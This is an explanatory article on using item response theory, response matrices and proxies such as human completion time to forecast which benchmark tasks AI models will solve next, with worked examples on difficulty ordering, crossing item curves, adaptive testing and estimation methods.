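# Item response theory and task difficulty as predictors of which tasks AI will solve first

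## Predicting which tasks AI will solve next: the question and its data

A new AI model usually solves most of the tasks that earlier models solved and some that they failed, but it still fails the rest. Predicting which of the remaining tasks AI will solve next requires a measure of task difficulty that also applies to models nobody has built yet. Researchers estimate difficulty in two main ways. Some use the successes and failures of existing models, applying item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Others use information available before any model tries the task, chiefly how long it takes a skilled person.

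Benchmark designers have the most immediate use for an answer. They build the standard sets of tasks on which developers test models, and a task that every model fails or every model passes doesn't help tell models apart, so they look for tasks just past the current limit. Finding those tasks by trial costs money. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives $350 to $500 as the average cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimates that collecting ten outcomes for each of 100 tasks would take 1,000 runs and about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), whereas estimating difficulty from the task descriptions would take about four million tokens but give a much rougher result.

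Forecasters also need to know which tasks AI will solve next, because from a trend in average scores they can estimate only roughly how many more tasks models will solve. The problem is worse for people who set safety thresholds, the points at which a developer or a government demands extra safeguards, because they worry about particular tasks and want some warning. Policy decisions increasingly rest on benchmark results, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, and an average over hundreds of tasks is a coarse measure for that purpose.

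*CWE-bench* (2026), an example of a better instrument, fitted an IRT model to results on 250 security tasks and found 66 (48 to 78, allowing for sampling error) that even the strongest agent should solve less than half the time. Those 66 are the candidates for what AI will solve next. The fit puts them in a rough order but does not predict when they will be solved.

### The response matrix

The data form a response matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per item. Each cell records whether the model succeeded or failed on that item. An item is a single task or question in a benchmark. "Task" is the more natural word when the work has several steps, as in repairing a program.

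For work of that kind, each row has to describe both the model and its scaffold, the software through which the model acts on a computer. The scaffold supplies tools, prompts and a working loop, and it affects the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on one benchmark with two versions of the model Claude Opus. Switching scaffolds raised one version's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's. Krsteski and Meyer therefore give each combination of model and scaffold its own row.

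Real response matrices are mostly holes. The main dataset of Krsteski and Meyer has 497 rows and 5,230 columns, or about 2.6 million cells, while their entire corpus holds 415,470 outcomes. At least five cells in six are therefore empty. The gaps are what make the obvious measure of difficulty, the share of models that fail a task, untrustworthy. Here is an invented matrix with four models and five tasks, in which 1 stands for success, 0 for failure and a dash for "never tried":

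| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **Failure rate** | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Task 5 is probably harder than task 4, though they look equally hard in the bottom row. All four models tried tasks 1 to 3. A solved none of them, B one, C two and D all three, which ranks the models from weakest to strongest. Only A, the weakest, failed task 4, but C, the second strongest, failed task 5. The models that tried task 4 had the same results on it as on task 1, and those that tried task 5 had the same results on it as on task 3. If every model had tried every task, the failure rates would probably have been 25% for task 4 and 75% for task 5.

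The ranking from easiest to hardest is tasks 1 and 4, then task 2, then tasks 3 and 5. A ranking like this, for a stated group of models or people, is called a difficulty order. IRT produces one by the same reasoning, but uses probabilities instead of judging by eye.

The gaps in real tables are also not random. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For question-and-answer and similar benchmarks, they ran 12 models, from very small to very large. For benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent, they used existing results from 15 to 66 leading commercial models, because weak models solve almost none of these tasks. A 50% failure rate therefore does not indicate the same difficulty in both groups of benchmarks.

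Sun and colleagues conclude that, in general, difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail. But when every model has tried every task, the simplest IRT model ranks the tasks exactly as their failure counts do, regardless of which models failed. In *CWE-bench*, where every agent tried every task four times, the estimated abilities likewise follow the agents' success rates. The fit still adds a common scale for agents and tasks, which gives the chance that a given agent solves a given task. More elaborate IRT models do use the pattern of failures even when the data are complete, because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes, two problems that the same fraction of models solve need not be equally informative.

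How hard a result is to predict depends on which part of the table is missing. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes filling scattered gaps as a largely solved problem. It says that predicting a new column, for a question no one has ever attempted, works in some restricted domains, and that predicting a new row, for a model that does not exist yet, is at the frontier of research. Predicting which tasks AI will solve next means predicting a new row, and the columns with the fewest successes matter most.

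### When a task has fallen

The definition of "solved" matters because a model that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. A task can count as solved when any model first succeeds on any try, when the best model succeeds half the time, or when the best model succeeds 80% of the time.

A model that solves an open mathematical problem once may not solve it reliably. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check. In the official run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per problem, the best model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Epoch's staff then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Over all attempts, the same model solved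 five problems at least once. It solved one in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and each of the remaining two in one out of three.

AI has solved five of the problems at least once. Three meet the 50% standard, one of them barely. At most two meet the 80% standard, and even that count is generous, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed in four out of four attempts about one time in sixteen. Every successful attempt on the three problems solved less reliably also cost more than the official $300.

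The right standard for calling a task solved depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone worried about misuse should watch for first successes, since an attacker can retry after failing. Someone who wants to automate the task will need a success rate of 80% or higher. The choice of standard can change the order in which tasks are solved as well as the dates, because the time between a first lucky success and dependable performance may differ between tasks. Here, a task counts as solved when the best available model reaches a stated chance of completing it, 50% unless another figure is given.

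First successes may still be useful as an early signal. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers an earlier set of 290 difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In October 2025 the best single run solved 29% of them, while 57% had been solved by some model in at least one run. Epoch argued that if a model can find the right ideas once, later models are more likely to find them reliably. This argument holds only where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as it is on these problems, because most of the answers are large numbers or long expressions. Repetition also has limits, since 100 further attempts on each of ten unsolved problems produced no successes. Epoch also proposed treating later gains on problems that some model had already solved as improved reliability, and gains on previously unsolved problems as new abilities.

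### Two routes and a shared assumption

Estimating difficulty from a response matrix has the advantage of measuring what models find hard. But the tasks of interest here are the ones that every model has tried and failed. These all have the same column of zeros, so we cannot tell from the results alone which is closest to being solved.

It is therefore useful to have a proxy, a property of the task that correlates with difficulty and can be found without running a model. The best-known proxy is human time, which is how long a skilled person without prior knowledge of the particular task needs to complete it. Others are exam statistics, expert ratings and features of the task's text. Krsteski and Meyer class human completion time among the signals available only after someone has done the task. That is true of measured times, but an expert can estimate the time without anyone doing the task.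 Either figure can be known before any AI model has attempted the task.

Both routes assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all models. If task X is harder than task Y for today's models, it must also be harder for next year's, or else difficulties learned from past models are little help in predicting how future models will do. The worked example used this assumption to fill in missing results. Nobody had tested model D on task 4, and the guess that it would succeed was based on D being stronger in general.

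The assumption is plausible as a first approximation. Epoch AI found that of the 165 FrontierMath problems that some model had solved, 140 had been solved in at least two of six separate collections of runs. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only one that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other model did. The assumption fails for some items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, some of the better models got certain questions wrong more often than weaker ones did. The whole forecast also depends on a separate question, whether the order of difficulty holds from one generation of models to the next.

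### From school exams to language models

IRT comes from educational testing. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published its simplest model in 1960, and Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service developed much of the general theory in the 1950s and 1960s. It has since been used for the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to language processing, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They took 180 pairs of sentences, asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and collected answers from nearly 1,000 people on each half of the set. Difficulty therefore meant difficulty for people, and a program's ability score showed how it compared with them. Later work used models as the test-takers, at first mostly to shorten benchmarks by selecting the most informative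 questions. Sun and colleagues now call the method widely adopted in benchmark analysis. Their own study uses a dozen models as test-takers, compared with about a thousand people in the 2016 study.

### Why item-level results are scarce

Every benchmark run produces a row of a response matrix, but most of these rows are never published. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. Reporting has not obviously improved since then. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had released the item-by-item outputs needed to check the claim, although the files would have come to only a few megabytes.

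Burnell and colleagues list several reasons for not sharing the data: cleaning and documenting it takes extra work, researchers get no reward for doing so, and they fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. Incompatible records add to the problem. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats in the results they gathered, and they note that LLaMA 65B received MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because different groups used different testing software.

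The more principled reason is contamination. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may memorize the answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, published 30 items and withheld 112 for this reason. Contamination is a much weaker reason to withhold results, because a table of ones and zeros under anonymous labels reveals no questions and is all that a basic IRT fit requires. Predicting difficulty from a task's content does require the content, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for releasing that too, with held-out sets, verified access or a delay before release as safeguards.

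The same paper addresses cost well. The responses already exist when an evaluation ends, so evaluators only have to convert, check and upload files to release them, whereas an outsider who wants the same data has to run everything again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing just the runs in their own collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent evaluations, which are far more expensive.

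Without item-level results, researchers use each benchmark's average score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did so deliberately, to cover more benchmarks, so its method can compare whole benchmarks but cannot be used to predict which of a benchmark's questions AI will solve first. Item-level results are scarcest for the long, practical tasks that interest forecasters most. Ge and colleagues report that many major agent benchmarks publish no task-level data, and their own study uses four coding benchmarks that do.

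## How item response theory orders tasks by difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) uses a response matrix to fit a curve for each item, which gives the chance of success at every level of ability. Ranking tasks by difficulty means comparing their curves, which is easy as long as the curves never cross. They never cross in the simplest IRT model, but they can in more flexible versions, where one task can be easier than another for weak AI models and harder for strong ones.

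Every version below makes two assumptions. The first is that a single number, the ability θ, captures everything about an AI model that affects its chance of solving an item (item response models with several abilities relax this). The second is that among AI models of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more or less likely.

### The Rasch model

In the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model (1PL), items differ only in difficulty. The chance P that an AI model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

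P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.718).

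In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this model to order the items of six benchmarks by difficulty. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models, and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 AI models per benchmark. They cut each ordered list into ten equal bins and then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the order carried over to new models, at least for groups of items. Each bin held roughly 75 to 1,200 items, so average accuracy could fall steadily across the bins even if many individual items were out of order.

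### Slope, floor and ceiling

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds the discrimination a, which sets how steeply an item's curve rises:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The difficulty b is still the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. With a = 2, moving from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises the chance from 27% to 73%. With a = 0.5, the same move raises it only from 44% to 56%. A flat curve means something other than general ability decides many outcomes. Sometimes the item itself is faulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

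Anyone ranking tasks by published difficulties should check which formula produced them. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) writes the 2PL model as P = σ(aθ − δ) and calls δ the difficulty. This δ equals a times b. It determines the chance of success at θ = 0, whereas b is the ability at which that chance is one half. As the worked example below shows, b and δ can rank two tasks in opposite orders.

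Multiple-choice questions call for a third item parameter, because a test-taker who knows nothing still picks the right option now and then. The 3PL model puts a floor c under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

For blind guessing among four options, c is 0.25. At θ = b the chance is then halfway between the floor and 1, or 62.5%, so b no longer marks the 50% point. The 4PL model adds a ceiling d:

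P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The ceiling on a task's success rate, d, matters when a forecast requires a high success rate. If an unreliable test environment causes one attempt in four to fail, d is 0.75, and even the most able model can't reach an 80% success rate on that task.

For language models, the floor may have little to do with guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that it can also reflect a bias towards certain answers, prompt conventions, or memorised questions. Weak models may do well on a question they have memorised even if the underlying skill is hard.

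The choice among these formulas barely affects predictions of total scores. Kipnis and colleagues fitted the 2PL, 3PL and 4PL models to 350 items from each of six benchmarks, using responses from thousands of AI models, and then predicted scores on the full benchmarks. The typical error was between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points, and switching formulas changed it by less than 0.1 points on every benchmark. But errors in placing individual items can cancel out in a total score, so this result is weak evidence about whether the choice affects the order of the items.

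### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Analysts choose where zero falls on the Rasch model's scale, often by setting the average difficulty or the average ability to zero, so an ability of zero does not mean an absence of ability. Data cannot determine where zero belongs because, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, a constant added to every ability and every difficulty cancels in θ − b and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

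The unit is just as arbitrary in the 2PL model. If we double every θ and every b and halve every a, the product a(θ − b) stays the same. Analysts often set the unit by giving the abilities a standard deviation of 1. In the Rasch model, the fixed slope of 1 sets the unit, but only for a given set of items. If another benchmark's items separated the same AI models twice as sharply, the models' abilities would spread over twice as many units.

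Shifting or stretching the difficulty scale does not change the order of the tasks. However, difficulty values from separate fits cannot be compared unless the fits share items or test-takers, so two tasks with a difficulty of 1.3 in different fits may not be equally hard. A one-unit gap in difficulty also does not correspond to a fixed number of months, which makes it hard to predict dates from the scale.

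### When curves cross

Under the Rasch model, every test-taker faces the same difficulty order. If two items have difficulties b₁ < b₂, then θ − b₁ is larger than θ − b₂ for any ability θ. Because σ is an increasing function, the chance of success is higher on item 1. This holds for every θ, so item 1 is easier for the weakest AI model, the strongest, and any future one that the Rasch model describes. On a graph, the items' curves are copies of a single S-shape shifted left or right, so they never meet.

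The order is also the same for every standard of success. Solving the formula for the ability at which the chance reaches a level p gives

θ_p = b + ln(p/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The added term is 0 for a 50% standard, 1.39 for 80% and −1.39 for 20%, whatever the item. A stricter standard asks for the same extra ability on every task, so the order stays put.

In the 2PL model, the corresponding formula is

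θ_p = b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a.

The extra ability needed to get from a 50% to an 80% chance of success now depends on the item's slope, and is much larger for a flat item than for a steep one. Any two curves with different slopes cross exactly once, at θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)/(a₁ − a₂), where the chance of success is the same on both items.

Suppose task A has a = 2 and b = 1.0, and task B has a = 0.5 and b = 1.3. Their curves cross at θ = (2.0 − 0.65)/1.5 = 0.9, where the chance of success is 45% on both tasks. Task B is easier at abilities below 0.9, and task A is easier at abilities above 0.9.

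| Standard of success | Ability needed for task A | Ability needed for task B | Reached first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | −1.47 | B |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.30 | A |
| 80% | 1.69 | 4.07 | A |

Someone watching for early signs of success would see B first. Someone waiting for dependable performance would get A much sooner, since B needs four times as much extra ability as A to climb from 20% to 80%. (By δ, the difficulty in Kipnis and colleagues' formula, A scores 2.0 and B 0.65, which makes A look like the harder task throughout.)

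The example also shows that a task with a lower success rate today can reach 50% first. If the best AI model today has an ability of 0.5, it solves B 40% of the time and A only 27% of the time. A still reaches 50% before B if ability then rises gradually.

Some crossings do not affect which task comes first at the success rates that forecasters care about. If B's difficulty were 4.0 and its slope still 0.5, the curves would cross at θ = 0, where both chances are 12%, and A would come first at all three standards in the table. Tasks far apart in difficulty usually keep their order at the success rates of interest, so the order is mainly in doubt for tasks close in difficulty.

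Estimates of how much slopes differ in practice are shaky. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, fitted the 2PL model to 29 AI models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They capped discrimination at 5, and the estimates ran from 0 to that cap, with a median of 1.49. Without the cap, between 14% and 26% of the items would have exceeded 5, depending on the random starting point of the fit. With so few test-takers, a question can separate strong from weak models almost perfectly by chance, which gives it an implausibly steep curve. The differences between subjects were more stable. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty and the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, while computer science and AI questions had the highest median discrimination, 2.63. A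 2PL curve has no floor to allow for lucky guesses, so guessing on these multiple-choice questions may account for some of the flat slopes.

*JE-IRT* (2025) reports a more serious problem. In a 2PL fit to 3,000 items, many discriminations were zero or negative, and a negative value means that stronger AI models do worse on the item. The paper concludes that no single ability scale can order language models across a benchmark. But the fit looks poor. It predicted near-unanimous success or failure on 42.5% of the items, while the AI models were actually unanimous on 2.7%. Some of the zero and negative values may therefore come from the estimation. Wrong answer keys are another possible cause, since a strong model will tend to disagree with a wrong key.

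Even a well-estimated slope may depend more on an item's wording than on its content. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate IRT models to the same 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages, using 102 AI models. They compared the item rankings with a coefficient that is 1 when all languages agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree only by chance. In the 2PL fits, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination (the slope). Fits to separate halves of the model pool agreed well within a language, so noise was not the main reason for the disagreement. If translating a problem can reorder the slopes, the task order at an 80% standard, which depends on slopes, is less secure than the order at 50%.

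Dhar and colleagues found that the 2PL model fitted most of their datasets better than the Rasch model did, and the 3PL model better still, so assuming equal slopes discards real differences. But the estimated slopes are the least stable numbers in the fit. Some test designers who favour the Rasch model avoid having to estimate slopes by investigating items that do not fit the model and dropping them if they find a good reason. A forecaster cannot do that, because the tasks of interest are given in advance.

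### Invariant item ordering

Psychometricians call a difficulty order that holds at every ability an invariant item ordering. Sijtsma and Hemker (1998), in *Nonparametric polytomous IRT models for invariant item ordering*, give the formal definition. For items that are either right or wrong, a set of k items has the property if we can number them so that

P₁(θ) ≤ P₂(θ) ≤ … ≤ P_k(θ) for every θ.

Item 1 is then the hardest for everyone and item k the easiest, apart from ties. The definition belongs to a tradition, begun by the political scientist Rob Mokken in 1971, that makes assumptions only about the shape of the curves and does not require a specific formula such as the logistic. The basic version assumes that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. A stricter version, double monotonicity, also assumes that the curves of different items do not cross.

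Without this property, each standard of success needs its own list of which tasks AI will solve next. In the 2PL model, the list for a 50% chance of success sorts tasks by b, and the list for an 80% chance sorts them by b + 1.39/a.

An invariant item ordering, in which items have the same order of difficulty at every ability level, is much harder to guarantee than a dependable ranking of test-takers. Sijtsma and Hemker (2000), in *A Taxonomy of IRT Models for Ordering Persons and Items*, examined ten IRT models for right-or-wrong items. Under all ten, test-takers with higher total scores tend to have higher ability, but only three guarantee an invariant item ordering. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) observes that under the 2PL model, an AI model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, so the order of the AI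 models is fixed even though the order of the items is not. The same data can therefore support a sound leaderboard without supporting a sound prediction of which tasks AI will solve next.

Fitting the Rasch model cannot show that the items have an invariant order, because its curves never cross no matter what the data look like. A proper test has to leave the curves free. *Investigating an invariant item ordering for polytomously scored items* (2010) proposed the usual method, and Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, describe its steps:

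1. Rank the items by their overall success rates.
2. For each pair of items, group the test-takers by their scores on all the other items. This score stands in for ability.
3. In each group, compare the success rates on the two items. A statistically significant reversal of the overall order, in even one group, counts as a violation.
4. Remove the item with the most violations and start again, until no violations remain.

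With enough test-takers, the test would flag tasks A and B above as a pair, because low-scoring groups would do better on B than on A and high-scoring groups would do the opposite.

Once a set of items has passed the pairwise test, the coefficient H^T measures how consistently test-takers follow the order. It drops whenever a stronger test-taker fails an item that a weaker one passes, and it equals 1 if that never happens. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, which applied H^T to a test of reasoning with visual patterns, treats values below 0.3 as insufficient and values of 0.5 or more as strong. H^T cannot replace the pairwise test because it can be positive even when curves cross, as Koopman and Braeken point out.

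They also consider full invariance unrealistic for many tests and suggest the weaker goal of ordering clusters of items. In the loosest version, the average success rate of one cluster must be at least as high as that of the next at every ability level, but the order of individual items may change with ability. The ten bins used by Kordi and colleagues come close to a check for this kind of order. For forecasting, a cluster order would support claims such as "AI will solve most tasks in this group before most tasks in that one", which are less specific than a ranked list but still useful.

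The pairwise test has two limitations when applied to AI. First, it needs many test-takers in each score group, and agent benchmarks often have only a few dozen. Second, it can detect crossings only within the range of abilities that existing AI models cover, while a forecast concerns the range above it. More data would not fix this second limitation. If the best available model had an ability of 0.5, no test could detect that A and B cross at 0.9.

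Researchers have also used Mokken's ideas to clean up benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) scores each item by how well a consistently rising relationship links it to the other items, which helps to expose wrong answer keys. This method addresses the basic assumption that curves rise with ability, but it does not test whether they cross.

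### Item information and adaptive testing

An item is useful for measuring an AI model only if we cannot be sure of the result beforehand. Item information makes this idea exact. For the 2PL model, the information that an item provides at ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The Rasch formula is the same with a = 1. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so information peaks where ability equals difficulty, at a value of a²/4. The peak is 1.0 for task A and 0.0625 for task B, so at their peaks, sixteen tasks like B give as much information as one like A. Guessing reduces the information an item gives. With a guessing floor of 0.25, an item whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability gives only 60% of the information it would give without the floor.

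Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). A hundred tasks like A, with difficulties near the test-taker's ability, would give a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a hundred tasks like B.

Which items are most informative depends on ability. At θ = −1.47, where B has a 20% chance of success and A less than 1%, B is more informative despite its flat curve. Sharma and colleagues found that the total information in their subset of Humanity's Last Exam dropped sharply above θ = 0, where the strongest AI models were, though the exact location of the information peak changed with the starting point of the fit. They had to leave 85 of their original 513 questions out of the fit because all 29 models got them wrong.

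An adaptive test starts with a provisional estimate of ability, gives the item with the most information at that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong one to an easier item. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues adapted this procedure to language models and called it Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), using results from 102 language models. They then tracked six other models through their initial training by testing 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved versions) of each. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded close relatives of these six from the 102.

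The study compared three ways of scoring a checkpoint: plain accuracy on randomly chosen items, IRT ability on randomly chosen items, and IRT ability on adaptively chosen items. One measure of quality was the error in using a score on one benchmark to predict a checkpoint's rank on another that tests the same skill. The other was how much the score varied between successive checkpoints, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

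| Measure and method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error: random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank error: random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank error: adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation: random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Fluctuation: random items, IRT ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluctuation: adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

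With 100 items, using IRT ability instead of accuracy accounted for most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing the items adaptively accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation. An earlier complaint was that IRT makes benchmark scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for existing IRT methods with fixed sets of items and attributed the noise to the lack of adaptation. The number of items needed for a given precision also varied. For one model on HellaSwag, about 20 were enough early in training, but more than 80 were needed in the middle.

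Much of the gain depends on the estimated discriminations, because information grows with a². In a session of 100 MMLU items, the adaptive method picked 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, against 0.75 for random choice. Using discriminations worked less well for the fixed subsets that Dhar and colleagues tested. They kept the half of each benchmark with the most information at θ = 0 and checked whether accuracy on that half ranked AI models as the full benchmark did. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the median rank correlation for AI models left out of the fit was 1.00 with Rasch information and 0.83 with 2PL information. The two studies do not directly conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues scored AI models by estimated ability and chose new items for each one. Together, they suggest that 2PL information works well within a full adaptive procedure and is riskier for choosing a fixed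 subset.

Fluid Benchmarking is good evidence that item difficulties learned from one group of AI models help to measure others. The procedure gave checkpoints harder items as they improved, and their scores made sense. The study is much weaker evidence about the order in which AI models come to solve tasks. Its measures all concern ranking and tracking models, and it did not test whether a model in training began to solve individual items in order of difficulty. The adaptive method also avoids items with flat curves, whose place in the order is the least certain.

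A single scale shared across benchmarks can hide a decline on one of them. Amber-6.7B, one of the six models, got worse during training at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single scale to all six benchmarks, Amber-6.7B's estimated ability went up, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They then went back to separate scales.

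Adaptive testing doesn't help with unsolved items either. Items that none of the 102 models had solved received effectively the same maximum difficulty, and a stronger AI model would soon reach them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with fresh results. This keeps the measurement of new AI models accurate, but it can separate the unsolved items only after models have solved some of them, and those successes are what a forecaster wants to predict.

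## Estimating difficulty from model results, and when the estimates mislead

Difficulty estimates based on model results are most trustworthy for items that some AI models solve and others fail, and least trustworthy for items that no model has solved, which are the ones a forecaster wants to rank.

### From raw results to difficulties

Estimating difficulty starts with choosing models. A good pool covers a wide range of ability and contains few near-copies, which add little new information. Sun and colleagues ranked models by overall ability, cut the ranking into intervals, and took one model from each, plus a few from the top and bottom. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8.

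The analyst then reduces repeated runs to one entry per cell. Recording a success whenever most runs succeed is simple, but it treats four successes in ten the same as none. Keeping the success rate avoids this loss. Sun and colleagues ran each model up to 32 times per item on most of their benchmarks and fitted the rates. More runs reduce the noise in a cell, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that extra runs do not add test-takers.

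The usual scale sets the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the estimates depend on which models are in the pool. Adding twenty weak models would change every item's difficulty value even though the items stayed the same.

A program then searches for the abilities and item parameters that best explain the results. A simple version alternates between adjusting the abilities with the item parameters fixed and adjusting the item parameters with the abilities fixed, until the estimates stop changing. In the 2PL model, which multiplies ability by discrimination, the estimates can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Land and Bikel reduced this risk by first estimating abilities from the 16,300 items whose results agreed with the models' overall ranking. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item separately.

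The last step is to check the fit. One way is to hide some cells of the response matrix and predict them from the rest. Another, which *Reliable and Efficient* applied to 184 language models and 25 datasets, is to sort the models into six ability groups and compare predicted with actual success rates in each group. Sun and colleagues ran seven checks, four on the response matrix and three on the fitting procedure, and all 25 of their benchmarks passed. But no check of this kind can show whether an unsolved item's estimated difficulty is accurate, because if every model failed the item, a prediction of failure is correct whether the item is slightly too hard for them or far too hard.

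### Four fitting methods

The most obvious way to fit the curves is joint maximum likelihood, which picks the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed results most probable. Each additional model adds another unknown ability to estimate, so errors in the item estimates may not vanish even with many models. Paquin and Jain (2026) rejected the method for this reason in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* Researchers who fit benchmark data often use one of four other methods.

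Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters first, without estimating each model's ability. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. This is the classical method in educational testing, but it can fail on large benchmarks. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran mirt, a widely used program for this method, on results from 2,211 models. It worked on benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but failed to converge on four larger ones, with 1,192 to 12,032 items. Qu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution, but their explanation is plausible: items with nearly the same result for every model make the calculation unstable, and AI benchmarks have many of these.

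Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which parameter values are plausible. It then draws thousands of sets of values, favouring those that fit both the prior and the results. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each difficulty is. Sun and colleagues used this method. The main drawback of MCMC is that it is slow. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes the most accurate Bayesian algorithms as "prohibitively slow".

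Variational inference also uses a prior, but instead of taking a long series of draws, it adjusts a simpler distribution until it closely approximates the posterior. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reported that this matched the accuracy of MCMC and ran orders of magnitude faster. Paquin and Jain used variational inference to fit a model to about 14 million responses. But in simulations by Qu and colleagues, py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives.

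Neural estimators train networks to produce the parameters. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSN-IRT, which uses two networks. One turns a model's label into an ability, and the other turns an item's label into the four parameters of the 4PL model. The 4PL formula converts these numbers into a chance of success. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions match the results.

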